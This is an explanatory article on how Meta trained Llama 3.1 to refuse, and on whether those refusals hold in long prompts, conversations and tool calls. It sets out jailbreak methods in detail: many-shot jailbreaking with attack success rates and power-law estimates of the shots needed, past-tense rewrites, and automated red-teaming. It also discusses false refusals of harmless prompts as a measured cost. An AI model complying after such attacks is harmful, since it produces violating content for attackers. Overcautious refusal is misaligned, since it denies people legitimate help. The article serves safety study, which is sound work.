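# Safety training in Llama 3 for long prompts, multi-turn conversations and tool use

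## What is Llama 3.1, and how does a chat model learn to refuse?

Llama 3.1 is a family of large language models that Meta released on 23 July 2024. A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. Meta tuned these models to work as chat assistants. They are "open-weight", which means that anyone can download the weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine what the network computes, and run or retrain the models on their own hardware.

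Part of the tuning trains the models to decline some requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud. The simplest training example is a short request followed by a refusal. Llama 3.1, however, also accepts prompts as long as a book, holds conversations over many exchanges, and writes commands for search engines and other programs. Experiments are needed to show whether refusals learned from short, single requests also occur in those settings. Meta describes its work on this problem in a technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), or the Llama 3 report for short.

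### The April and the July models

Meta (2024) announced the first Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights (8B and 70B), on 18 April 2024. Meta intended them for use in English and trained them on passages of up to 8,192 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Llama 3.1, released that July, added a much larger 405B model and new versions of the 8B and 70B (Meta, *Introducing Llama 3.1*, 2024). All three sizes take prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, support eight languages and can use tools.

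Meta calls the July models "Llama 3" throughout the Llama 3 report, although every result in it is for Llama 3.1. Each size comes as a pre-trained or base model, which continues text, and as an "Instruct" model, which Meta tuned for chat. The base versions of Llama 3.1 already accept long prompts, but only the Instruct versions use tools. Meta has since released newer families, and in its prompt format documentation, *Llama 3.1*, it tells developers to replace the 3.1 70B chat model with Llama 3.3 70B.

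### The text behind a chat

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The context window is the maximum number of tokens this computation can include. In Meta's sample of English, one Llama 3 token covers 3.94 characters on average, so the April release's window holds about 32,000 characters, about the length of a long magazine article, and the July release's holds about half a million, about the length of a novel.

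Meta lengthened the context window near the end of pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of general text. It extended the 405B model's window in six steps, over roughly 800 billion tokens. Before each move to the next length, the model had to pass two checks of its ability: it had to regain its scores on short texts and retrieve facts planted anywhere in a text of the new length. The model learns to refuse later, in post-training, when it can already process 128,000 tokens.

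The model receives a chat as one continuous text. Special markers divide the text into messages and give each message a role. Meta's *Llama 3*, the documentation of the April format, lists three roles: system, for the developer's standing instructions; user, for the person; and assistant, for the model. The text always ends with a marker that opens a new assistant message, and the model continues from there. In Meta's example, a system message sets up a travel assistant, and the user asks for the capital of France, then what to do there, then for a detailed list of attractions. When the model answers the last question, its input contains both earlier questions and both earlier answers. The format doesn't guarantee that the model wrote those answers, because whoever assembles the text can fill in the assistant's past messages by hand.

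Llama 3.1 added a fourth role, which Meta calls "ipython", for messages from tools. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is structured output that requests a search, a calculation or some other function. A separate program runs the call and adds the result to the text as a message in the tool role. The model then continues from there.

### How a refusal becomes a training target

Post-training of Llama 3.1 starts with human judgements. Annotators converse with the models and at each turn compare responses from two different models. They state how strongly they prefer one, and they can edit the preferred response to improve it. Meta discards pairs in which the responses differ only slightly. It then trains a reward model, a network that scores responses, on the remaining judgements.

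In rejection sampling, the latest chat model then generates a batch of responses to each prompt, typically between 10 and 30, and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce these selected responses, along with synthetic data and a small amount of human-curated data. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one. Meta ran this cycle six times, each time with new preference judgements and with synthetic data from the latest models.

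Suppose that a user asks for an anonymous note to frighten a neighbour into moving out. An annotator writes the desired reply: "I can't help with a note meant to frighten someone. If noise is the problem, I can draft a polite letter." In SFT the request and the reply form one text, but only the tokens of the reply count towards the loss, the number that training pushes down. With x for everything before the reply and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the reply, the loss is

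loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the model at first gives the opening token of the refusal a probability of 5%, that token contributes −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 90%, it contributes about 0.1. These probabilities are conditional on the request, but the request's own tokens don't count toward the loss.

For DPO the same request comes with two replies, the refusal as the preferred one and the threatening note as the rejected one. Write G for the amount by which the log-probability of a reply has grown since DPO began. The loss for the pair is

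loss = −log σ(β × (G of the preferred reply − G of the rejected reply))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that the Llama 3 report puts at 0.1. The loss falls as the gap widens. But the gap can also widen while both replies become less likely, so Meta added a term, with a weight of 0.2, that rewards the probability of the preferred reply directly. A second pair can teach the limit of the refusal: if the user asks for a firm letter about the noise, the letter is the preferred reply and a refusal is the rejected one.

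Both formulas change the probability of certain replies after certain texts, and neither contains a rule against intimidation. Their effect on replies to other texts depends on what the network generalizes from the examples. Refusal transfer occurs when the model refuses in a setting that its refusal examples did not contain.

Most of the training examples were short. In the helpfulness part of the SFT data, the average example had 4.7 turns and 846 tokens, less than 1% of the full context window. Long-context examples made up 0.11% of that data, and the DPO data contained no long prompts. These figures exclude the safety data, which Meta assembled separately.

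Two findings in the same paper bear indirectly on transfer. When Meta ran SFT with short data only, the model lost much of the long-context ability it had gained in pre-training, and mixing in about 0.1% synthetic long examples gave the best balance between short and long tasks. This result concerns ability rather than safety, but it shows that training on short examples can worsen behaviour on long prompts. Meta also writes that safety training in English does not readily transfer to other languages, although some languages benefited more than others. It gives no numbers for that comparison. A change of language leaves the meaning of a request intact, so if refusals can be lost there, they may also be lost when the format changes.

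### Why a safety score needs two numbers

Meta measures refusals with two rates. The violation rate (VR) is the share of adversarial prompts that get a response that breaks the safety policy. Adversarial prompts are written to draw out such responses. The false refusal rate (FRR) is the share of borderline prompts that the model wrongly refuses. A borderline prompt resembles a harmful one but has a safe and helpful answer. Meta's example is a question about how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend, which means drawing attention away from them.

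Imagine four models, each tested on 100 adversarial and 100 borderline prompts:

| Invented model | VR | FRR |
|---|---|---|
| A: refuses everything | 0% | 100% |
| B: answers everything | 100% | 0% |
| C: 4 violations, 8 false refusals | 4% | 8% |
| D: 2 violations, 45 false refusals | 2% | 45% |

Both rates are needed to compare the models, since the useless model A has the best VR and model B, which helps with anything, has the best FRR. D has a better VR than C, with two fewer violations, but it also refused 37 more harmless requests. How many false refusals are acceptable to prevent one violation depends on the harm in question, and there is no formula for deciding it.

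A model can also have a low VR without refusing often. If it loses track of a long prompt and writes something irrelevant, it has neither violated the policy nor refused. It therefore helps to know how well the model does on harmless tasks in the same setting, and Meta did track helpfulness benchmarks alongside the two rates. Meta's safety benchmarks contain more than 4,000 prompts for each capability or language, some single-turn and some multi-turn. The benchmarks are internal, and Meta acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce the numbers. A VR measured on a different set of prompts is not comparable with Meta's, since harder attacks produce a higher rate from the same model.

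### What changes in the new settings

A long prompt can end with the exact request that the model refuses when it stands alone. The text before that request may run to tens of thousands of tokens. It can be a document that the user wants to discuss, or a fabricated chat history in which an assistant complies with one harmful request after another, a method known as many-shot jailbreaking. In the training example about the neighbour, the refusal came almost directly after the request. Here the model has to produce the same refusal when the request is a tiny part of the input.

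Even a short multi-turn conversation can be difficult, because a user can spread a harmful purpose over messages that each look acceptable, so that no single message resembles an adversarial prompt from the training data. The input also includes the model's own earlier replies, so if the model has already helped with the first steps, its next reply continues a text in which the assistant is cooperating.

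Tool use changes both the prompt and the output. The prompt contains descriptions of functions and often an instruction to answer in a fixed format. In one example in Meta's documentation, the model answers a question about the weather with only a function name and its parameters. A refusal there would be an ordinary sentence where the format requires structured data. The tool's result is later added to the text, though neither the user nor the model wrote it. A program may also act on a harmful tool call before any person has read it.

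Meta warns that the 8B chat model cannot reliably hold a conversation when the prompt also contains tool definitions. This makes refusal hard to separate from ability, because if the model fails to refuse such a prompt, it may have lost the ability to answer in prose.

### What a test of transfer needs

A clean test starts with copies of one base model. All of them get the same helpfulness training, including harmless examples from the new setting so that they can work in it. One copy, the short-only model, then learns to refuse from short, single requests. Another, the targeted model, gets the same refusal examples plus some from the new setting. The short-only model should get an equal number of extra short examples. Otherwise, the amount of refusal data could explain a difference between the two. A third copy gets no refusal training and serves as the baseline. The researcher measures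 VR and FRR for every copy in the new setting, and also on short requests to check that the refusal training worked.

Suppose that in the new setting the baseline model has a VR of 80%, the short-only model 30% and the targeted model 5%, with similar false refusal rates. Short training then reduced the VR by 50 points and targeted training reduced it by 75, so about two thirds of the effect carried over. If the short-only and targeted models both had a VR of 30%, missing examples would not explain the remaining violations. Other explanations might be the size of the model or the strength of the attack.

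An attack on the released Llama 3.1 provides only part of this comparison. Meta says that it fine-tuned the models on examples of safe behaviour in prompts that contain unsafe demonstrations, though we can't tell from the weights which examples it used. The released model therefore resembles the targeted copy, and there is no short-only copy to compare it with. If it refuses, that may be due to the targeted data. An attack that makes it comply has overcome whatever training Meta gave it, which matters to anyone who deploys the model but doesn't show what short refusal training would have done alone.

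The April 8B model is a poor substitute for the missing copy. Meta trained it before the longer window and the tool role existed, but too much else changed between the releases. Its pre-training data ends in March 2023, according to Meta, while that of the July models ends in December 2023, according to Microsoft's catalogue page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. Meta also used proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method, in the April post-training but not in July, and for Llama 3.1 it used the 405B model to improve the post-training of the smaller ones. The April model also cannot take in a prompt of 100,000 tokens. Researchers have to build the comparison themselves, which they can do because Meta released the Llama 3.1 base models along with the chat models.

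## What safety data does Meta say it added?

Meta describes its safety fine-tuning in one short section of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Most of that section explains in general terms where the prompts came from, how the replies should sound and in what proportions Meta mixed the data. Meta writes that the work covers "many capabilities", but doesn't mention long prompts, conversations or tools there. It describes what it added for those settings in scattered remarks elsewhere in the paper, and only implies some of it.

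### The prompts

Most of the safety data came from people working for outside vendors. By contrast, Meta writes in *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), the post that accompanied the release, that it generated most of its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples synthetically.

Meta found errors and inconsistencies in its human data, especially where the safety policy makes fine distinctions. For example, one annotator might refuse to write a stern letter to a noisy neighbour while another writes it, which would give the model conflicting examples. Meta built AI-assisted annotation tools to support its quality checks, but doesn't describe how they work. It also published a summary of Llama 3.1, called a model card, alongside the model. According to the copy in Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* (2024), Meta used classifiers based on language models to select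 good prompts and responses.

Meta also reports that the quality of its safety data mattered more than the quantity. It bases this on "extensive ablations" (experiments that change or remove one part of the training and measure the effect), but it publishes none of the results. If this is right, a modest number of careful examples might be enough to teach refusal in a new setting, and a small dataset would not by itself be a sign of weak training.

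Meta also generated adversarial prompts automatically to widen the coverage. In one method, a language model receives a carefully written system message with sample prompts and produces more of the same kind. In another, it alters existing prompts to use a newly discovered method of attack. Meta also used Rainbow Teaming, a search method that Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2024. It fills a grid in which one axis might list types of harm and the other styles of attack. Each cell holds the most effective prompt found so far for its combination. A language model rewrites a prompt from the grid to suit another cell, and the new version replaces the one there if it works better. Because the grid has a cell for every combination, this method is less likely to collect variants of the same trick than a search for successful attacks alone.

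Such a grid could have an axis for format, with single requests, conversations and tool calls as its values. Meta doesn't name the axes it used, so its mention of Rainbow Teaming doesn't indicate whether the grid covered the new settings.

### The replies

To improve users' experience, Meta wrote a guideline on the tone of refusals and applied it to all new safety data. It revised the replies in older data to match, using both model rewrites and human edits, and checked the tone with a classifier. A tone guideline applies to prose, and the safety section doesn't describe what a refusal should look like when the expected output is a tool call.

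DPO needs two replies to each prompt, and here Meta reports a more technical finding. Pairs taught the model particularly well when the two replies were "nearly orthogonal in an embedding space". An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network assigns to a text. Texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

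cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In two dimensions, (3, 1) and (3, 2) have a cosine of about 0.96, while (3, 1) and (−1, 3) have a cosine of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

If a user asks for an anonymous note to frighten a neighbour, two refusals would have similar embeddings even if one also offers to draft a polite letter. Training on that pair mostly teaches the model whether to add the offer. A refusal and the threatening note differ in almost everything, so training on them teaches the model whether to write the note at all.

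Meta doesn't explain why dissimilar pairs work better, but its general account of DPO suggests one reason. When the same token occurs in both replies, training has to make it more likely and less likely at once. Meta suspected that this conflict was causing faulty output, so it left formatting tokens out of the DPO loss. Replies with little in common may reduce the conflict further. Meta doesn't name the embedding model, give a threshold for "nearly", or report the size of the benefit. The criterion compares only the replies, so it would apply in the same way whether the prompt was one sentence or a hundred pages.

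### The mix, and why model size matters

For SFT, Meta combined the safety data with the helpfulness data, as it had done for Llama 2, the previous generation. It then had to set the ratio of safety to helpfulness examples and the ratio of adversarial to borderline prompts. It raised the share of borderline prompts in the more difficult risk areas. Without such prompts, a model could learn to refuse based on a single word. For example, if every training prompt that mentioned poison ended in a refusal, the word alone would predict the refusal. Adding questions about keeping poisons away from children, with helpful answers, would remove that shortcut.

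The paper's Figure 18 plots the VR and FRR that resulted from different mixes of safety and helpfulness data in models of two sizes. A good mix keeps both rates low. Meta found that its 8B models needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70B models to reach comparable safety. Reaching a low VR also caused more false refusals in the 8B models. Meta attributes this to the larger models' better ability to tell adversarial prompts from borderline ones. It therefore prepared different safety mixes for different model sizes, including for DPO.

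The figure shows the direction of the effect, but neither its caption nor the text states the proportions. The effect still matters for interpreting later tests, because Meta's headline safety results are for the 405B model, while outside researchers often use the 8B, which runs on modest hardware. A failure of the 8B doesn't establish that the 405B fails too, and a good result for the 405B offers little assurance about the 8B. Differences between sizes are also hard to explain. If the 70B refuses in long prompts and the 8B does not, the cause could be either model size or the different data Meta used to train them.

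### An audit of the three additions

Meta's launch post claims that its "evaluations and mitigations" grew along with the model's abilities, and it gives languages and the context window as examples. The evidence for specific training data differs a good deal between the three settings:

| Setting | What Meta discloses about safety training data | How directly |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts filled with unsafe examples | The SFT data includes safe behaviour after unsafe demonstrations | Stated outright |
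| Adversarial conversations | Red-team findings, some from multi-turn attacks, fed the safety tuning data | Implied |
| Tool calls | Llama Guard 3's training drew on safety fine-tuning data in connection with tool use | Mentioned in passing |

Meta does not say how many safety examples it added for long prompts, multi-turn conversations or tool use. It also publishes no sample of this data and no comparison between models trained with and without it. The paper prints one adversarial prompt about a long document and one for a search tool, but both come from the benchmarks, and it prints no example of a multi-turn conversation.

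*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says that Meta responded to many-shot jailbreaking by training on examples of safe behaviour after unsafe demonstrations, and that this significantly reduced the violation rate (VR). It doesn't give the rate before the change, the number of demonstrations in each example, the length of the examples, or the kind of request that came last. "Safe behaviour" could mean that the model refuses a harmful request after seeing many harmful answers, that it answers a harmless one normally, or both. Meta also built a benchmark of questions about long documents with potentially harmful content, but the paper describes no training data for that case.

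Meta gives only indirect evidence that it added safety data for multi-turn conversations. Its red team, the group that attacks the models to find weaknesses before release, used both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Meta writes that it used the red team's findings to improve its safety tuning datasets. It also says it developed mitigations from these findings and from results on its internal benchmarks, which include multi-turn prompts. Some adversarial conversations probably reached the training data this way, but annotators could also have turned multi-turn findings into single-turn examples. For instance, an annotator who learns that a fictional setting weakens refusals can write that trick into a single request, and the resulting example would teach the model nothing about the effect of earlier turns.

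The only evidence that Meta added safety data for tool calls is one sentence about Llama Guard 3, the separate classifier that Meta supplies to screen inputs and outputs. According to that sentence, Meta collected labelled prompts and responses for new capabilities "such as multilingual and tool use", and also used data it had collected for safety fine-tuning. This suggests that the safety fine-tuning data contained tool-use examples, but Meta may have collected those examples for the classifier alone and combined them with general safety data. The model card doesn't resolve this. In its paragraph on tool use, Meta says that developers are responsible for connecting the model to tools and for setting a policy for their own application.

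### What the data statistics can tell

Meta's statistics for its helpfulness data give some idea of how much practice the model had with long prompts. The long-context examples, 0.11% of the SFT mix, average 38,136 tokens, about 45 times the overall average of 846. Out of every 10,000 examples, 11 are long, which gives

long examples: 11 × 38,136 ≈ 419,000 tokens

all examples: 10,000 × 846.1 ≈ 8,461,000 tokens

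share: 419,000 ÷ 8,461,000 ≈ 5%

Meta rounds the 0.11% figure, so the true share of tokens could be anywhere from 4.7% to 5.2%. About one in nine hundred examples was long, but these contained about one in twenty tokens.

This figure overstates the weight of long examples in training, because nearly all of a long example is prompt, which doesn't count towards the SFT loss. The final response in a long example averages 740.5 tokens, against 310.4 for the whole set. In the same 10,000 examples, long examples therefore contain about 8,100 of the 3.1 million final-response tokens, or 0.26%. If the loss counts only final responses, the model processed a fair amount of long text but received about 0.26% of its direct corrections there. Both shares describe the data as Meta lists it. Meta repeated some sources during training and reduced others, so the proportions the model was trained on may have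 been different.

The long examples were summaries, questions about documents, and tasks on code repositories, nearly all of them synthetic. In all three types, the right response is to do what the user asks. A model with no other long examples would have been trained to refuse only in short prompts. Any refusals in long prompts must have come from the safety data, which the table leaves out, so it doesn't show how many safety examples there were, how long they were, or how many contained unsafe demonstrations.

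General English examples make up more than half the mix and average 6.3 turns, so the model had a lot of practice with multi-turn conversations. A refusal is therefore unlikely to fail merely because the input contains several turns. The averages don't show whether the model practised refusing after it had already cooperated for several turns. The statistics are even less useful for tool use, because Meta combines it with reasoning in a single category that accounts for 21% of the examples.

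The human preference data, which Meta used for the reward model and DPO, has no long-context category. Meta kept its standard short-context recipe for DPO after finding that this did not harm long-context performance as long as the SFT model was already good at long tasks. It suspects that DPO has too few training steps to do much damage. Meta also mentions the unsafe demonstrations only in connection with SFT. This and the short-context DPO recipe suggest that the defence against many-shot jailbreaking depends on SFT.

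Meta could have included long preference pairs in its safety training, which it describes as the general method "with modifications". Prompts full of unsafe examples could also have counted as short-context data. At 100 tokens per exchange, 40 exchanges take 4,000 tokens, about half the window of the April models. The launch post lists reinforcement learning with human feedback as a further step in every round, whereas the paper describes only SFT followed by DPO. People often use that term loosely for preference training in general, and Meta may have done the same.

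Only DPO trains the model to prefer a safe reply over a particular unsafe one. If the DPO data contained no prompts with unsafe demonstrations, the model was never trained on this comparison in the setting where an unsafe reply is most likely.

### Refusals in another language or another tense

Meta's most direct finding about refusal transfer is that English safety training "does not readily transfer" to other languages. Meta links the problem to nuanced policies and local context. It concluded that it had to collect safety data for each language, more for some than for others. It added adversarial and borderline examples in steps while monitoring the rates of violations and false refusals.

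It is debatable how far this carries over to long prompts or tool calls. A model is usually less capable in languages it has seen less of, so it may understand a request too poorly to notice the harm in it. Meta's red team noticed the same limit in attacks, where prompts in languages with little training data could draw out violating replies, but these were often too poor to be of much practical use. Not all findings on languages agree with Meta's. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) cites work by Li and colleagues to support the view that preference training tends to generalize across languages. Meta's wording, "not readily", leaves room for some generalization.

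Andriushchenko and Flammarion made a much smaller change in their own experiment. They took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to turn each one into a question about the past. They gave each target model 20 such rewrites per request and counted the attack as a success if at least one reply was harmful. One of the eight models in the main test was the April release of Llama 3 8B. It gave no harmful reply to the direct requests, but the past-tense versions succeeded for 27 of the 100 requests when GPT-4 judged the replies, and for 9 when Llama 3 70B did.

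The 8B model was the most resistant of the eight by GPT-4's count, helped by a system message the researchers gave it to encourage refusals. The other models kept their default messages. The success rate for GPT-4o rose from 1% to 88%.

Some of the increase might come from giving the attacker 20 attempts instead of one, rather than from the tense. Two results count against this explanation. A single rewrite succeeded for 57% of the requests to GPT-4o. And when the researchers put the requests into the future tense, with the same 20 attempts, the rate for Llama 3 8B was 11%, well below the 27% for the past tense. A more serious reservation is that the past tense changes a request's apparent purpose as well as its wording. A question about how people once did something sounds like history, and most questions about history deserve an answer. The models may have generalized sensibly from their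 training even though they gave harmful details.

The researchers then tried to close the gap with targeted data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 of the requests, each with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They kept the number of refusals fixed and varied the number of ordinary conversations mixed in with them:

| Refusals as a share of the fine-tuning data | Successful past-tense attacks | Borderline requests refused |
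|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

This comes close to a comparison between a short-only and a targeted model, but it lacks a copy trained on 394 additional present-tense refusals. Part of the improvement could therefore come from a general increase in caution, which the last column shows did occur. But general caution doesn't explain the 2% mix well, because successful attacks fell by 50 percentage points while wrong refusals rose by only three. A few hundred examples among roughly 19,000 ordinary conversations closed most of a specific gap.

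The study isn't direct evidence about Llama 3.1, which had different post-training, and the models it tested are now old. It does show that refusals learned from direct requests could fail even on short, single-turn requests. It also suggests that Meta's approach of adding examples from the weak setting is reasonable. The missing false refusal figures matter because, at 30%, the study's defence was perfect but the model also refused most of the borderline requests.

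### What Meta has disclosed since

Later Llama documents add little about the training data. Llama 3.3 was released in December 2024, and its model card, Meta's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct*, refers readers to the Llama 3 paper for details of the safety mitigations. The card repeats the Llama 3.1 card almost word for word in saying that the fine-tuning data combined human data from vendors with synthetic data, and that classifiers selected the best of both. Meta lists dedicated safety benchmarks for long context and for tool calls, but again lists no training examples for either, and does not mention adversarial conversations in the safety section. The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* entry rates the fine-tuning data as "nowhere disclosed or documented", apart from an assurance that its quality was high.

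Meta's April 2025 card for Llama 4, *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, uses the same sentence about vendors and synthetic data. The context window had grown to 1 million tokens in one model and 10 million in the other, which is nearly 80 times that of Llama 3.1. The card still lists long context among the capabilities for which Meta built safety benchmarks, but it no longer lists tool calls. It emphasizes reducing refusals of harmless prompts. The safeguards section doesn't mention multi-turn attacks, although this is not evidence that Meta stopped testing for them. In its *Llama 4 Series Vulnerability Assessment*, the security company Protect AI writes that Meta developed GOAT, a tool that automatically simulates adversarial users, to improve the safety of these models.

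In 2026 Meta moved to a new model family, Muse, and a new type of report. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concentrates on catastrophic risks (chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) and also discusses content safety and general behaviour. Meta has promised that reports of this type will cover its risk assessments, evaluation results, reasons for deployment and remaining limitations. It does not list training data, so the reports would be useful for judging how a finished model behaves but would not necessarily show which examples taught it to refuse.

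Outsiders cannot retrain Muse Spark to find out because it is proprietary, but they can retrain Muse Glimmer, a 30B model released on 10 August 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as Meta's first open-weight release since Llama 4. The model card *Muse Glimmer 30B* lists "agentic risk" policies separately from content safety, which covers refusing harmful requests and giving calibrated answers to borderline ones. This suggests that Meta now treats harmful actions by a model that uses tools as a separate problem from harmful text.

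## Why can many unsafe examples in a prompt overcome refusal training?

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model will usually translate it, even without an instruction to do so. Performance usually improves with more examples, and a longer context window has room for more of them.

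The examples can also show an assistant complying with harmful requests. A model with refusal training will probably still refuse if the prompt contains only a handful of these exchanges, but it often complies if there are hundreds, according to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a research summary from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Ordinary chat websites don't let users write the assistant's past messages, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can.

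### Five models and up to 256 shots

In the full paper, Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all of them now old. They gave all five models yes/no questions about psychopathic traits. After about 128 examples of the psychopathic answer, every model gave that answer nearly all the time. The other tests used Claude 2.0 alone. In one, the prompt showed an assistant insulting people who had asked harmless questions. In another, both the examples and the final request broke AI companies' usage policies, which makes this test the closest to Meta's adversarial prompts. The share of harmful responses rose with the number of shots:

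| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Claude 2.0 would have appeared safe against this attack in a test with only eight shots. Some members of the team repeated the experiment with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The attack succeeded 31% of the time with 128 shots, compared with 2% for the best other attack previously tried on Claude 2.0.

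The examples don't have to match the topic of the final request if they are varied enough. When all of them concerned discrimination, Claude 2.0 still refused requests for help with deception. When they came from every category except deception, the attack worked about as well as with matching examples. In most other categories, mismatched examples were less effective than matching ones, but the attack's success rate still rose as more were added. Varied examples apparently teach the model that this assistant answers anything, so it also answers kinds of requests that the examples don't include.

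### The power law

The rates in the table barely change between one and eight shots, so it is unclear whether the early examples have any effect. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of prewritten harmful answers, the same quantity that SFT minimizes for replies the developer wants. A lower NLL means that the model is more likely to give the harmful answer, and NLL can reveal changes in that likelihood even when the model almost never gives the answer.

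Averaged over many requests, the NLL after n shots followed a power law:

NLL(n) = C·n^(−α) + K

C sets the height of the curve, α sets how quickly it falls, and K is a floor that the NLL approaches as n grows. When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

log NLL(n) = log C − α·log n

This is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Its intercept is log C, the value at one shot, where log n is zero. Its slope is −α, so when α = 0.5, doubling the number of shots multiplies the NLL by about 0.71. Anil and colleagues treat the intercept as a measure of behaviour with no examples, although the formula has no finite value at n = 0. A variant in their appendix, which replaces n with 1 + n/n₀, is finite at n = 0 and also fits small numbers of shots better.

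The NLL adds up the contributions of all the tokens in one particular answer, so it is not a violation rate. A 200-token answer has an NLL of about 139 even if the model gives every token a probability of 50%, and the model could also comply in thousands of other wordings. An NLL level that indicates a successful attack for one set of requests therefore can't be applied to another.

The same kind of curve appeared on six harmless benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. This suggests that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning with harmful content, and that suppressing it might also damage useful in-context learning. Anil and colleagues offer a simplified model of how a power law could arise. In this model, one component of the network averages information from all n examples. Random differences between examples make the average deviate from its long-run value, and the expected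 square of the deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The probability of a harmful answer approaches its limit at the same rate, which is a power law with exponent 1. They didn't test whether real models work this way.

Larger models often learned faster from the examples. Within the Claude 2.0 family, the exponent α increased with model size, so larger models needed fewer shots to reach the same probability of a harmful answer. But on two harmless benchmarks, a formula with the same exponent for all sizes fitted an older model family well, and only the floor varied with size. The Claude result complicates Meta's finding that its 70B Llama 3.1 models needed a smaller proportion of safety data than its 8B models, because a larger model may be better at recognizing a harmful request and still comply after fewer examples.

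### How many shots an attack needs

Suppose that K is zero and an attack succeeds once the NLL has fallen to a threshold T. Setting C·n^(−α) equal to T and solving for n gives

n = (C/T)^(1/α)

With C/T = 10 and α = 0.5, the attack needs 10² = 100 shots. The next table compares this invented model with two defended versions, one with C doubled and one with α halved:

| Invented model | Shots needed | NLL at 1 shot | NLL at 256 shots |
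|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 10 T | 0.63 T |
| C doubled | 400 | 20 T | 1.25 T |
| α halved | 10,000 | 10 T | 2.5 T |

Doubling C multiplies the number of shots an attack needs by four, while halving α squares it. The longest attack for which Meta reports a result uses 256 shots. If a test stops there and records only success or failure, both defended models pass and look equally safe. Measuring the NLL would distinguish them, because on the logarithmic scale it falls twice as fast in the model with C doubled as in the one with α halved.

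A defence that only raises C may be enough if the context window is short. The longest prompts of harmful requests that Anil and colleagues used had nearly 70,000 tokens. If these were the 205-shot prompts, each exchange took about 340 tokens, and Llama 3.1's window could hold about 375 of them, just under the 400 needed, but 400 shorter exchanges would fit easily. Anil and colleagues also found that combining many-shot jailbreaking with another attack could lower the intercept. In the example, an addition that halves C reduces the number of shots needed from 400 back to 100.

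A positive floor, K, is a third form of protection. The number of examples needed becomes n = (C/(T − K))^(1/α), so if K is at least T, no number of examples is enough.

### What further training changed

Anil and colleagues tracked these curves while training models to be helpful and harmless, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and training favours those that score well. Both methods raised the intercept but did not reduce the slope. (One caption in the paper describes the intercept as falling, but this must be a mistake, since a lower intercept would make harmful answers more likely.) The trained models gave harmful answers less often when the prompt contained no examples, but each additional example was about as effective as before.

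They then trained on the attack itself. Each SFT prompt contained one to ten examples and was paired with a harmless reply. The data covered all eight combinations of harmful and benign example questions, example answers and final questions, so that the model would keep its ability to use long prompts. They tested the model with up to 30 examples. After about a billion tokens of this training, the intercept had risen but the slope for harmful answers was largely unchanged. Reinforcement learning on prompts with up to ten examples, using a smaller version of Claude 2.0, gave the same result, with little change in K.

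These experiments are the strongest reason to doubt that Meta's approach would work at every length, since Meta also trained on safe replies after unsafe examples. But the models in these experiments saw at most ten examples in training, which might not be enough to teach them to disregard a hundred. Anil and colleagues explicitly leave open that a different kind of fine-tuning could do better, and a later study, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), reports that fine-tuning did flatten the slope.

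### Refusal as a starting point

One way to explain the curves is to treat the prompt as evidence about which kind of assistant is speaking. Refusal training makes a refusing assistant far more probable at the outset. Every example of compliance fits a compliant assistant better, so the odds move in that direction. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turn this into a formula. In slightly simplified notation,

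log odds of the unwanted behaviour = b + γ·n^d

where b is the starting value, negative in a model that normally refuses, and γ is the strength of the evidence. The exponent d is less than 1, so later examples add less than earlier ones. The unwanted behaviour becomes more likely than not when the right-hand side passes zero.

They tested the formula on the 8B chat model of Llama 3.1, using up to 128 examples of yes/no answers from five undesirable or unusual personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. They also shifted b directly by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. For shifts left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The exact numbers of examples don't carry over to harmful instructions, though, because answering yes or no is a much smaller step than writing those out.

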